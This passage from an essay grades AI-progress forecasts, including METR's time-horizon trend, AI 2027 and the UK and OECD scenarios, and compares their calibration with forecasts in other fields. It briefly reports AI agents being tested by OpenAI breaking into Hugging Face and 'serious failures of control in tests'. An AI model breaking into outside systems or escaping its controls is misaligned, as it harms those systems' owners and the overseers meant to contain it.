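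Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend, which put the middle half of the dates in 2027 and early 2028. September 2027 would fall inside that range. It would also agree with the prediction in the paper's abstract that AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks "within 5 years", because that prediction has no earliest date.

### Whether the band was a forecast

In the paper's defence, Kwa and colleagues called the range a naive extrapolation and said that most of their uncertainty came from what it left out, namely future changes in the trend and whether the results applied to real tasks. On this view, the range estimates only when AI would reach a one-month time horizon if the past trend continued. The trend didn't continue, so the outcome can't show that the estimate was wrong.

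This is a fair reading, but it makes the range almost impossible to refute, because any large miss can count as a change in the trend. A planner also can't use it as an 80% range for the actual date, because it thoroughly covered uncertainty in the data behind the slope but left out the possibility that the slope would change. According to the paper, a doubling time twice as long would delay the one-month point by 4.8 years, while horizons half as long as measured would delay it by only 0.6 years.

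Kwa and colleagues had named several things that might change the trend. One was training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which might be a lasting source of progress or a single boost. Epoch AI later found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train on them. Another was AI helping to develop AI, which Kwa and colleagues expected to matter once horizons reached tens of hours. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The public can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence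 that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure in November, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

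Cotra allowed for such doubts in her January 2026 forecast of time horizons, and her range contains METR's November figure. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She had ten more months of data than Kwa and colleagues and was forecasting less than a year ahead, so her task was easier.

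The original paper also contained enough information to produce a wider range. A range from its slow limit, a doubling time of 249 days, to the 104-day trend would have run from 5.4 to 58 hours for November 2026. Although that range is wide, its 95% interval score, measured in doublings, is 3.4, compared with 49 for the range from the published interval (lower is better).

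## Scenario reports: AI 2027 and the sets of alternative futures

A scenario that describes a single course of events has no range, unlike METR's trend, whose range turned out too narrow. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which from 2025 onwards builds AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from automating all of its programming to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

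A story this detailed is easy to check and almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained 20 independent predictions, each 80% likely, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 1%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, broadly agreed that many of the specific events were unlikely. Readers were meant to find the date of superhuman AI and the general shape of the path reasonable.

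One wrong detail therefore proves little. The scenario describes a single path rather than a range, so no outcome can fall inside or outside it. A grader can still measure how far events have departed from that path, and can separately grade the date ranges published with it.

### How the authors scored the pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo scored 15 numerical predictions with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

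A grader can calculate the multiplier by comparing dates. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, so it moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace. For a benchmark, a grader can compare gains instead. In the story, the record on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The actual gain was therefore 2.5 points rather than 13, a multiplier of about 0.2.

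Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, though probably no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released two months before the story was published.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, but the figure depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first, so that computing counts only once, gives 58% to 66%. If the seven computing predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53%.

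The authors preferred the lower figures because they are more unsure how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing than how much computing there will be. That is a good reason, but the choice changes the forecast a lot. In the story, the rapid improvement begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 84% of the story's pace, it would begin after 25 months, in May 2027, and at 58% it would begin after 36 months, in April 2028.

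The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average hid the most important failure. By the forecasters' own estimate, *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17% of the prediction. The average came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice.

Much of the shortfall in uplift came from a starting estimate that was too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate for early 2025, and the uplift they saw at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Expressed as a multiplier, that is almost no progress, even if uplift was growing quickly from a lower level.

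A similar problem affects the comparison with METR's time horizons. The length of task that AI completes with 80% success was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model in which AI takes over programming in March 2027. But the published graph contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it showed. Grading the forecast as published requires using the lower figure.

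The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90% in August, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. At that pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. Some of the increase may come from changes to the list of predictions. The update dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the expired benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed badly.

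By then their largest error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the poll they used. In the discussion that followed, one author suggested that they might have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. That is reasonable for a forecast of dates, but removing a prediction after seeing it fail makes the record look better than it was.

### The path at the end of 2026

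The story's predictions for the end of 2026 are now close enough to check, at least roughly.

| Quantity | In the story or its model | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | About $81 billion in October (Anthropic) |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | About 14 hours if growth since May has matched METR's trend |
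| Overall AI progress sped up 1.7 times by AI | About April 2027 | November 2026, by an estimate for Anthropic |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months in early 2026 |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |

A single multiplier can't describe these mixed results, because revenue is well ahead of the scenario while task length is behind it. Task length started at about 15 minutes in March 2025. Growing to 14 hours took about 5.8 doublings, which is 65% of the 8.9 needed to reach the predicted three working weeks. At 3.6 months per doubling, it is about 11 months behind.

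Yet the world now appears to be ahead of AI 2027 on the speed of AI research, the measure that had looked worst in February and best in November. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration it had found at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario.

This result is much less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Raising its central estimate, 2, to the power of 0.8 reproduces the 1.7, and doing the same to the interval gives 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, the world would probably be behind the story again. The estimate also covers only one company.

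The qualitative predictions have a mixed record too. AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and that companies would find ways to use them anyway. Coding agents spread faster than general personal assistants. But some successes were easy, and Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

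The story's main error about the race in 2025 was to give one company a large lead. This matters to the plot because a company that leads by only a month or two can hardly pause to check its systems without losing first place. The section on mid-2026, in which China's government merges its AI companies' efforts, also looks wrong, since the August update reported no sign of a merger. According to the same update, OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security that the story gives OpenBrain, because they could not yet protect themselves against current AI agents.

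### The ranges published beside the story

The date forecasts are easier to grade because they come with 80% ranges. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The later forecasts use a less demanding milestone, the *automated coder*, which a company has when it would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

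| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2026 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| April 2025 | Three FutureSearch forecasters | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2033 | After 2050 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
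| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The superhuman coder forecasts are all undecided, and so are the automated coder forecasts, unless an automated coder already exists. That is hard to rule out, because the definition depends on whether a company would give up its engineers before its AI, a choice no company has to make in practice. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and a grader might decide that one of them would now give up its engineers first. In that case, the automated coder would have arrived before all four forecast ranges began, though only weeks or months before Kokotajlo's and Halstead's.

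The forecasts' ranges also differ greatly in width. Kokotajlo's August range spans a little over three years, while Lifland's spans 43. If the automated coder arrives in 2028, both will contain it, but Kokotajlo's will have been far more useful to a planner. His is also the only range that could end before 2040 without the automated coder having arrived.

The output of the models behind these forecasts later changed a good deal. In May 2025, about a month after publication, Lifland revised two of the models in response to criticism, which made both medians two years later. The authors also found a programming error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models in December and put the typical date for the superhuman coder three to five years later than the April versions had. The new model gave a 9% chance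 that a superhuman coder would arrive before one of the old model's median dates.

New evidence accounted for little of that change. Where the shift was five years, about two came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate all coding, one from treating the computing used in experiments as a limit on research, and one from slower growth in computing and staff. The rest came from changes to other estimates. The April ranges covered uncertainty about the numbers in the models but much less of the chance that the models had the wrong form. Lifland allowed for that chance in his personal forecast, whose median was 2030 when his model's was December 2028.

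Then in 2026 the correction looked too large. Even with Kokotajlo's fast assumptions, the model's August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold or more in November. METR's estimate, converted as above, implies a speedup of at least that size. This puts the outcome above the model's 90% range, on the same effect that the authors had weakened eight months earlier. The miss is provisional, because the model did much better if the true figure was nearer 1.2.

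The authors had taken some false reassurance from agreement between methods. In August, extrapolations from task lengths, coding uplift and revenue all produced similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident than the model implied. The authors also warned that they might have unintentionally chosen assumptions that confirmed what they already believed.

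By November their methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. That spread has no stated probability. Several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so those methods could all be wrong together.

### How far the AGI forecasts moved

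Most of the recorded forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are medians. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists medians going back to 2018, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both authors' dates moved about a year and a half earlier by April.

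| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| December 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. In 2021 Lifland's views had roughly matched a forecast of a little more than 10% by 2036. If AGI arrives in the next few years, it will fall before the start of that older forecast's very wide range or just inside it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still gave a 6% chance that AGI would not exist in 2050.

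There is a limit to how often a forecaster should make large revisions, though such revisions don't by themselves show overconfidence. A forecaster who expects a probability to rise or fall on average should already have changed it. So a 14% probability should rise to 50% or more in a later forecast at most 28% of the time (0.14/0.50 = 0.28).

That is roughly what happened to Lifland. Spreading his December 2025 probability evenly between mid-2027 and mid-2032 gives about a 14% chance of an automated coder before 2028. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues thought it likely that a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, would arrive in 2027. A change that large should have been unlikely, but not extremely unlikely. The comparison slightly exaggerates the change, because since August the group's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

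Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also moved towards earlier dates but gave a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He argued that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster pace. If he is right, the forecasts changed abruptly in part because forecasters had discounted evidence they already had.

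### Whether the authors were confident in 2027

When AI Futures Project published its later dates in December 2025, several newspapers reported that it had postponed a confident prediction for 2027. The group replied that it had never been confident in any particular year.

*AI 2027* described faster progress than its team's median forecasts. On the day it appeared, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that other team members had later medians. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast. The forecast published with *AI 2027* gave medians from 2028 to 2033 for the arrival of a superhuman coder.

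AI 2027 uses 2027 because that was its authors' *mode*, the single year they thought most likely. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median and may still have a low probability. Lifland gave the superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030, an average of about 10% a year for the four years between. Even if 2027 was his most likely year, he probably gave it no more than a 15% chance.

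A reader of the story alone could easily have missed all this. In its introduction, the authors called the scenario their "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They added the explanation about the mode only in November 2025, and later admitted that they had not reported their medians very prominently. Astral Codex Ten explained that the story stayed in 2027 partly because the date "would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo's own AGI median had also been 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, which covered much of the time he was working on the story.

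The press then compared the old mode with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved between two and three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The authors are now closer to predicting 2027 than they were when they published the story. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher or a deliberate slowdown, that will count only moderately against them, since "likely" leaves a substantial chance of being wrong.

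### Two earlier narratives

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described each year up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten judged in April 2025 that nearly everything up to then had come true. Among the exceptions, the story put US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo expected had not come.

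That is an impressive record for a forecast he based almost entirely on intuition. But the scorecard comes from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a story gives no probabilities, so we can't tell how much the outcome should have surprised its author. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and readers remember this story because it did well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, which can't be graded yet, but his shorter-term revenue projections can be. He extended OpenAI's revenue growth to an annual rate of about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the rate was only about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. The same doubling every six months implied that a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Anthropic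 was at about $81 billion in October, so the figure was somewhat too high, but much closer than most forecasts from 2024. The AI Digest survey's median for 2025 was only about half the actual revenue.

Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training clusters of 2026 to need about a gigawatt of power and cost tens of billions of dollars, which matches the size of the data centres companies have been building. He thought some form of government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028, and it is too early to grade that forecast. He too gave single paths, so his successes show good judgement about trends, but we can't tell from them whether he knew how uncertain those trends were.

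### The British scenarios for 2030

A set of scenarios can at least contain the actual outcome. In October 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios differ on five factors, and the world of December 2026 can be placed on each.

| Uncertainty | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Very high in mathematics and programming, much lower in physical work |
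| Ownership and access | A few companies have the strongest models, with downloadable ones some months behind |
| Safety | Serious failures of control in tests, but no catastrophe |
| Level and distribution of use | Wide use, with US unemployment at 4.0% |
| Geopolitics | Rivalry between the United States and China |

The scenarios combine these in different ways.

| Scenario | Main features in 2030 | Fit so far |
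|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | New open-source agents are startlingly capable, and a few fast-moving people use them to great effect | Capability fits, but open models don't lead |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Businesses automate many jobs with capable but narrow systems, and unemployment rises | Business use fits, unemployment doesn't |
| AI "Wild West" | Many groups run moderately capable systems, with a great deal of misuse | Capability is already higher |
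| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A very general system passes its safety checks and spreads, but people doubt that the checks are enough | Closest |
| AI Disappoints | AI improves slowly and many businesses struggle to use it | Capability is already far higher |

The Knife Edge scenario correctly describes a combination of general ability, economic use and doubtful safety tests. It also includes a warning about the kind of failure that occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the scenario, a laboratory launches a service that it calls AGI, and evidence seems to support the claim. Whether today's models qualify as AGI depends on the definition.

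How much credit this deserves depends on how many combinations the set could have matched. If each of the five uncertainties had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and five scenarios could match at most five of them (16%) exactly. Four well-spaced scenarios, however, could match 24 of the 32 (75%) on at least four uncertainties. The Knife Edge scenario fits what happened on most of the five, so the set did reasonably well, but a random set with the same spread would often have done as well.

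The set also can't have a final grade before 2030. Only a collapse in the use or ability of AI would make AI Disappoints plausible again, but unemployment could still rise enough to make the workforce scenario a better description than Knife Edge.

None of the five British scenarios centers on AI settling famous open problems in mathematics, which it had begun to do by 2026, or on AI speeding up the work of the company that built it. That speedup drives the story in *AI 2027* and is now the main point of disagreement about when more powerful systems will arrive. A planner who used only the British scenarios would have prepared for very capable AI, but probably not for the possibility that its capability would increase much faster within a year or two.

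### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* early in 2026. Its four scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They range from a plateau near existing abilities to systems that match or exceed people in most or all areas. The OECD considered all four plausible.

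The scenarios cover such a wide range that the overall speed of progress was almost certain to fall within it. The set resembles a forecast that a benchmark score will lie between today's record and 100%. Events since then have ruled out an immediate stall, and progress in programming and mathematics points towards the faster scenarios, but overall progress could still slow before 2030.

A stricter test is whether one scenario describes all of AI's abilities together. The OECD's scales for measuring AI cover nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and the handling of objects. Progress across them has been very uneven. By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while robots still struggled with ordinary household work. A grader would choose the accelerating scenario based on problem solving but a slower one based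 on the handling of objects. Scenarios that differ only in overall speed can't easily describe such uneven progress.

### A range for electricity use

The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2024* report included a set of cases for 2026 that has nearly resolved. The report estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies used about 460 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2022, and it gave a range of 620 to 1,050 for 2026, with a central case just above 800. It did not state a probability for the range.

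This forecast can only be graded roughly, because final figures for 2026 don't exist yet. The agency later estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, not counting cryptocurrencies. If that grew by 12% to 20% a year, it would reach about 520 to 600 in 2026. The original report put cryptocurrencies at 110 terawatt-hours in 2022 and 160 in 2026. Adding 110 to the low figure and 160 to the high one gives a total of about 630 to 760, which is inside the range but below the central case.

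Excluding cryptocurrencies, the same electricity use would fall below the range. Comparing the 2024 range with a recent figure for data centres alone would therefore wrongly count the agency's forecast as a miss. The range was also wide, with an upper end 1.7 times its lower end for a date less than three years away. But the lower end was 35% above the 2022 level, so the agency had still ruled out flat electricity use, which was correct on these figures.

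## How the cases compare with each other and with forecasts in other fields

Most of the forecasting exercises graded so far stated a confidence level for their ranges, but the International Energy Agency did not. The table lists the exercises with at least some settled outcomes, and its last column separates shares based on a grader's published verdicts from shares computed here. The table leaves out single events that people can grade only because they happened early, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

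| Exercise | Forecast made | Horizon | Stated level | Settled outcomes | Share contained | Direction of misses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, people who named years | 2016 | 5 to 10 years | 80% | 9 milestones past their 90% year | 44% to 89% | Late | Computed |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | About 1 year so far | 80% | 29 milestones, most still undecided | Unknown, with at least 5 early misses | Early | Computed |
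| Hypermind contest | 2021 and 2022 | About 1 year | 90% | 6 | 50% | Too little progress | Published |
| Steinhardt's own forecasts | 2022 | 1 year | 80% | 2 | 100% | None | Published |
| Existential risk tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | About 2 years | 80% | 3 | 33% | Too little progress | Computed |
| Existential risk tournament, experts | 2022 | About 2 years | 80% | 3 | 100% | None | Computed |
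| AI Digest survey | 2024–25 | 1 year | 80% | 7 | 77% of 906 ranges | Both | Computed |
| Metaculus numerical questions | By 2021 | Varied | 50% | 16 | 13% | 8 fast, 6 slow | Published |
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | By 2023 | Up to about 2 years | 80% | 69 | Probably under 75% | Both | Computed |
| METR's time horizon trend | 2025 | 20 months | 95% | 1 | 0% | Too little progress | Computed |

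Seven of these rows give a usable share if we count only the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained about 31 of the 44 outcomes in those rows. The forecasters' ranges contained between 17 and 21, depending on how we grade the disputed milestones from 2016. The 44 outcomes overlap because scores on MATH and MMLU appear in three of the rows.

### Patterns in the misses

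When forecasts of benchmark scores missed, they were mostly too low. Hypermind's three misses and the superforecasters' two were all underestimates, and Metaculus users also underestimated benchmark progress in the AI Progress Tournament. But the five Hypermind and superforecaster misses involve only MATH and MMLU, and language models set all the records, so they amount to perhaps two or three independent surprises. The tendency to underestimate had weakened by 2025. Of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, two finished well above the median forecast, two close to it and one below.

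The choice of questions may explain part of this pattern. Organisers like tests that are new, far from solved and interesting to leading laboratories, and scores on such tests are the most likely to jump. A random sample of benchmarks would include many that researchers had abandoned, so it is risky to generalise from these questions to AI progress as a whole. The forecasters knew which tests the organisers had picked, though, so the selection doesn't excuse them.

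There is less evidence that forecasters expect too much from physical tasks, some games and public concern about AI. Angry Birds is the only certain late miss among the 2016 milestones. The disputed late misses include two more games, which may have been late for the same reason, and only one robot task, folding laundry. AI Digest's respondents, Carlini's readers and *AI 2027* all expected more public concern than there was, but their forecasts depend on much the same poll question, so they are weaker evidence of a repeated pattern than three independent results would be. The poll counts only people who name AI as the country's most important problem, so it misses anyone who has become far more worried about AI but still names the economy.

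One-year ranges seem to have contained the outcome more often than longer ones. The AI Digest ranges and Steinhardt's were for one year ahead, while METR's and the superforecasters' were for about two. Yet Hypermind's ranges, also for about a year, missed half the time, and forecasts with longer horizons didn't score worse in the AI Progress Tournament. The successful one-year forecasters had also seen earlier forecasts fail, which may have taught them to allow for surprises. The comparison is between nine outcomes and four, many of them related, so the difference could easily be chance.

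The AI Digest survey, which asked for ranges, also did better than the AI Impacts surveys, which asked about dates. But the surveys also differed in their respondents, subjects and the years they covered. Benchmark records also have a lower limit and usually an upper one, while a date can fall anywhere in the next century. The cleanest evidence on the effect of wording comes from within the 2016 survey, where people who named years had up to five late misses and those who gave probabilities had at most one.

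### Experiments on narrow ranges

Long before anyone surveyed AI researchers, psychologists knew that people give ranges that are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969, describes the classic experiment. Harvard students who knew the basics of decision analysis estimated ten quantities, such as American egg production in 1965. Their 50% ranges contained only about 33% of the true values. One group also gave 98% ranges, which missed 46% of the time instead of 2%, and another gave 99.8% ranges, which missed 40% of the time instead of 0.2%. The students evidently made little distinction between a 2% chance and a 0.2% chance.

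*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the experiments that followed. In most of them, people's 98% ranges missed between a fifth and a half of the answers. In one, people forecast figures such as the consumer price index with years of past data in front of them, and their 98% ranges missed 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past values as their range.

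Familiarity with a subject helps people set accurate ranges. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked 100 psychology students for 50% ranges. For things the students had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, the ranges contained 49% of the true values. For things they hadn't seen, such as the area of Singapore, the ranges contained 29%. The students gave wider ranges for unfamiliar quantities, with an upper end typically 3.6 times the lower one instead of 1.7 times, but these ranges were still too narrow.

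A person's ranges can also miss too often because their widths are inconsistent. If some are too wide and others too narrow, the narrow ones lose more hits than the wide ones gain, so coverage falls even when the average width is right. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that this accounted for part of the shortfall on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The main cause was that people's ranges were too narrow for what they knew, sometimes only 40% of the width they needed.

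### Finance chiefs and economists

Professionals can also give ranges that are too narrow, even when forecasting something they follow closely. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives forecast the coming year's return on the S&P 500 share index. They also gave a low figure and a high figure, and put the chance of the return falling below the low one at one in ten, and the chance of it rising above the high one at one in ten. These answers produced 13,346 ranges with a stated level of 80%, but only 36.3% of them contained the actual return. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points.

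The 13,346 forecasts come from forty quarterly surveys that cover only about ten separate years of returns, so they are much weaker evidence than 13,346 independent forecasts would be. Even with an allowance for the overlap, the shortfall is more than five times its standard error. Volatile markets don't fully explain the shortfall. In the calm period from mid-2003 to late 2006, coverage rose only to 59%. The executives' ten-year ranges were closer to a sensible width than their one-year ranges, so longer forecasts are not always more overconfident.

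Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues extended the record to 2017 in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020) and found that coverage had dropped to 24% since late 2011. The average forecast return and the average actual return in their sample were both 5.0%, so the executives had no overall lean towards optimism or pessimism. But they greatly underestimated how far a single year's return could stray from the average.

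Economists' overconfidence depends more clearly on how far ahead they forecast. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, they assign probabilities to bands of possible growth and inflation. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares the squared errors from 1982 to 2022 with the variance that the economists' answers implied. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times that variance, so the ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. Less than a year ahead, the economists were if anything slightly too cautious. The evidence of overconfidence is stronger for growth than for inflation, where the margin of error always included perfect calibration.

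A Berkeley study of the same survey, summarised in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), found that forecasters reported 53% confidence but were right 23% of the time. Such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the caution at short horizons. The two analyses may differ because they used different methods to turn probabilities for bands into a measure of confidence.

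### Weather and epidemics

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In one set of 432 forecasts reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, their 75% ranges contained 79% of the outcomes and their 50% ranges contained 54%. Weather forecasters predict the same quantity repeatedly and usually learn the answer within a day or two.

Epidemic modellers adopted a similar routine during COVID-19. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub started in April 2020 and each week combined the latest forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Modellers submitted percentiles as well as best guesses, so evaluators could check coverage separately for each state and each number of weeks ahead.

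The ranges failed most often when cases were rising fast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that coverage of the 95% ranges fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The same ranges would look much better if averaged over quiet and fast periods. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) scored 22 models of deaths and found that many gave narrow but inaccurate ranges. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that the Hub's combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any single model's.

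A sister project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, looked months ahead. Its projections depended on written assumptions about factors such as vaccination and new variants, so evaluators could tell whether a projection failed because the assumptions were wrong or because the range was too narrow even with the right assumptions. On average the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them, and while the assumptions held, coverage was near the stated level. Kwa and colleagues made a similar distinction when defending METR's trend line, although they assumed only that the trend would continue.

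### One scale for all the ranges

A 50% range and a 98% range are hard to compare directly, so we calculate how many times as wide each should have been to catch its stated share of outcomes. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, an 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations to each side. The finance executives' 80% ranges caught only 36.3% of outcomes, which corresponds to 0.47 standard deviations, so they should have been 1.28/0.47 = 2.7 times as wide.

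| Forecasters | Stated level | Share contained | Width needed (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | 75% | 79% | 0.9 times |
| AI Digest respondents | 80% | 77% | 1.1 times |
| Eleven AI language models | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Harvard students | 50% | 33% | 1.6 times |
| Hypermind forecasters | 90% | 50% | 2.4 times |
| Finance executives, 2001–2011 | 80% | 36.3% | 2.7 times |
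| Harvard students | 98% | 54% | 3.1 times |
| Metaculus users, by 2021 | 50% | 13% | 4.3 times |

The figures for Hypermind and Metaculus are very rough because they rest on only 6 and 16 outcomes, respectively. One more outcome inside the range would have cut the Metaculus figure from 4.3 to 2.8. Still, people forecasting AI don't look unusually overconfident. Their ranges were mostly too narrow, but so were those of students and finance executives, and the AI Digest respondents did better than both of those groups.

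On hard questions, the language models make a mistake similar to the one people make. Qin and Andriushchenko found that most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of answers above 100,000.

AI benchmark forecasts differ from the executives' forecasts in the direction of their errors. Stock returns fell below the executives' ranges 30.5% of the time and above them 33.2% of the time, so wider ranges would have been enough to fix the problem. The Hypermind forecasters' ranges were too low as well as too narrow, so widening them equally on both sides would have wasted half the extra width. The closest parallel is the growth phase of an epidemic, when recent data give every forecaster too low a starting point.

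### Why ranges are narrow and what widens them

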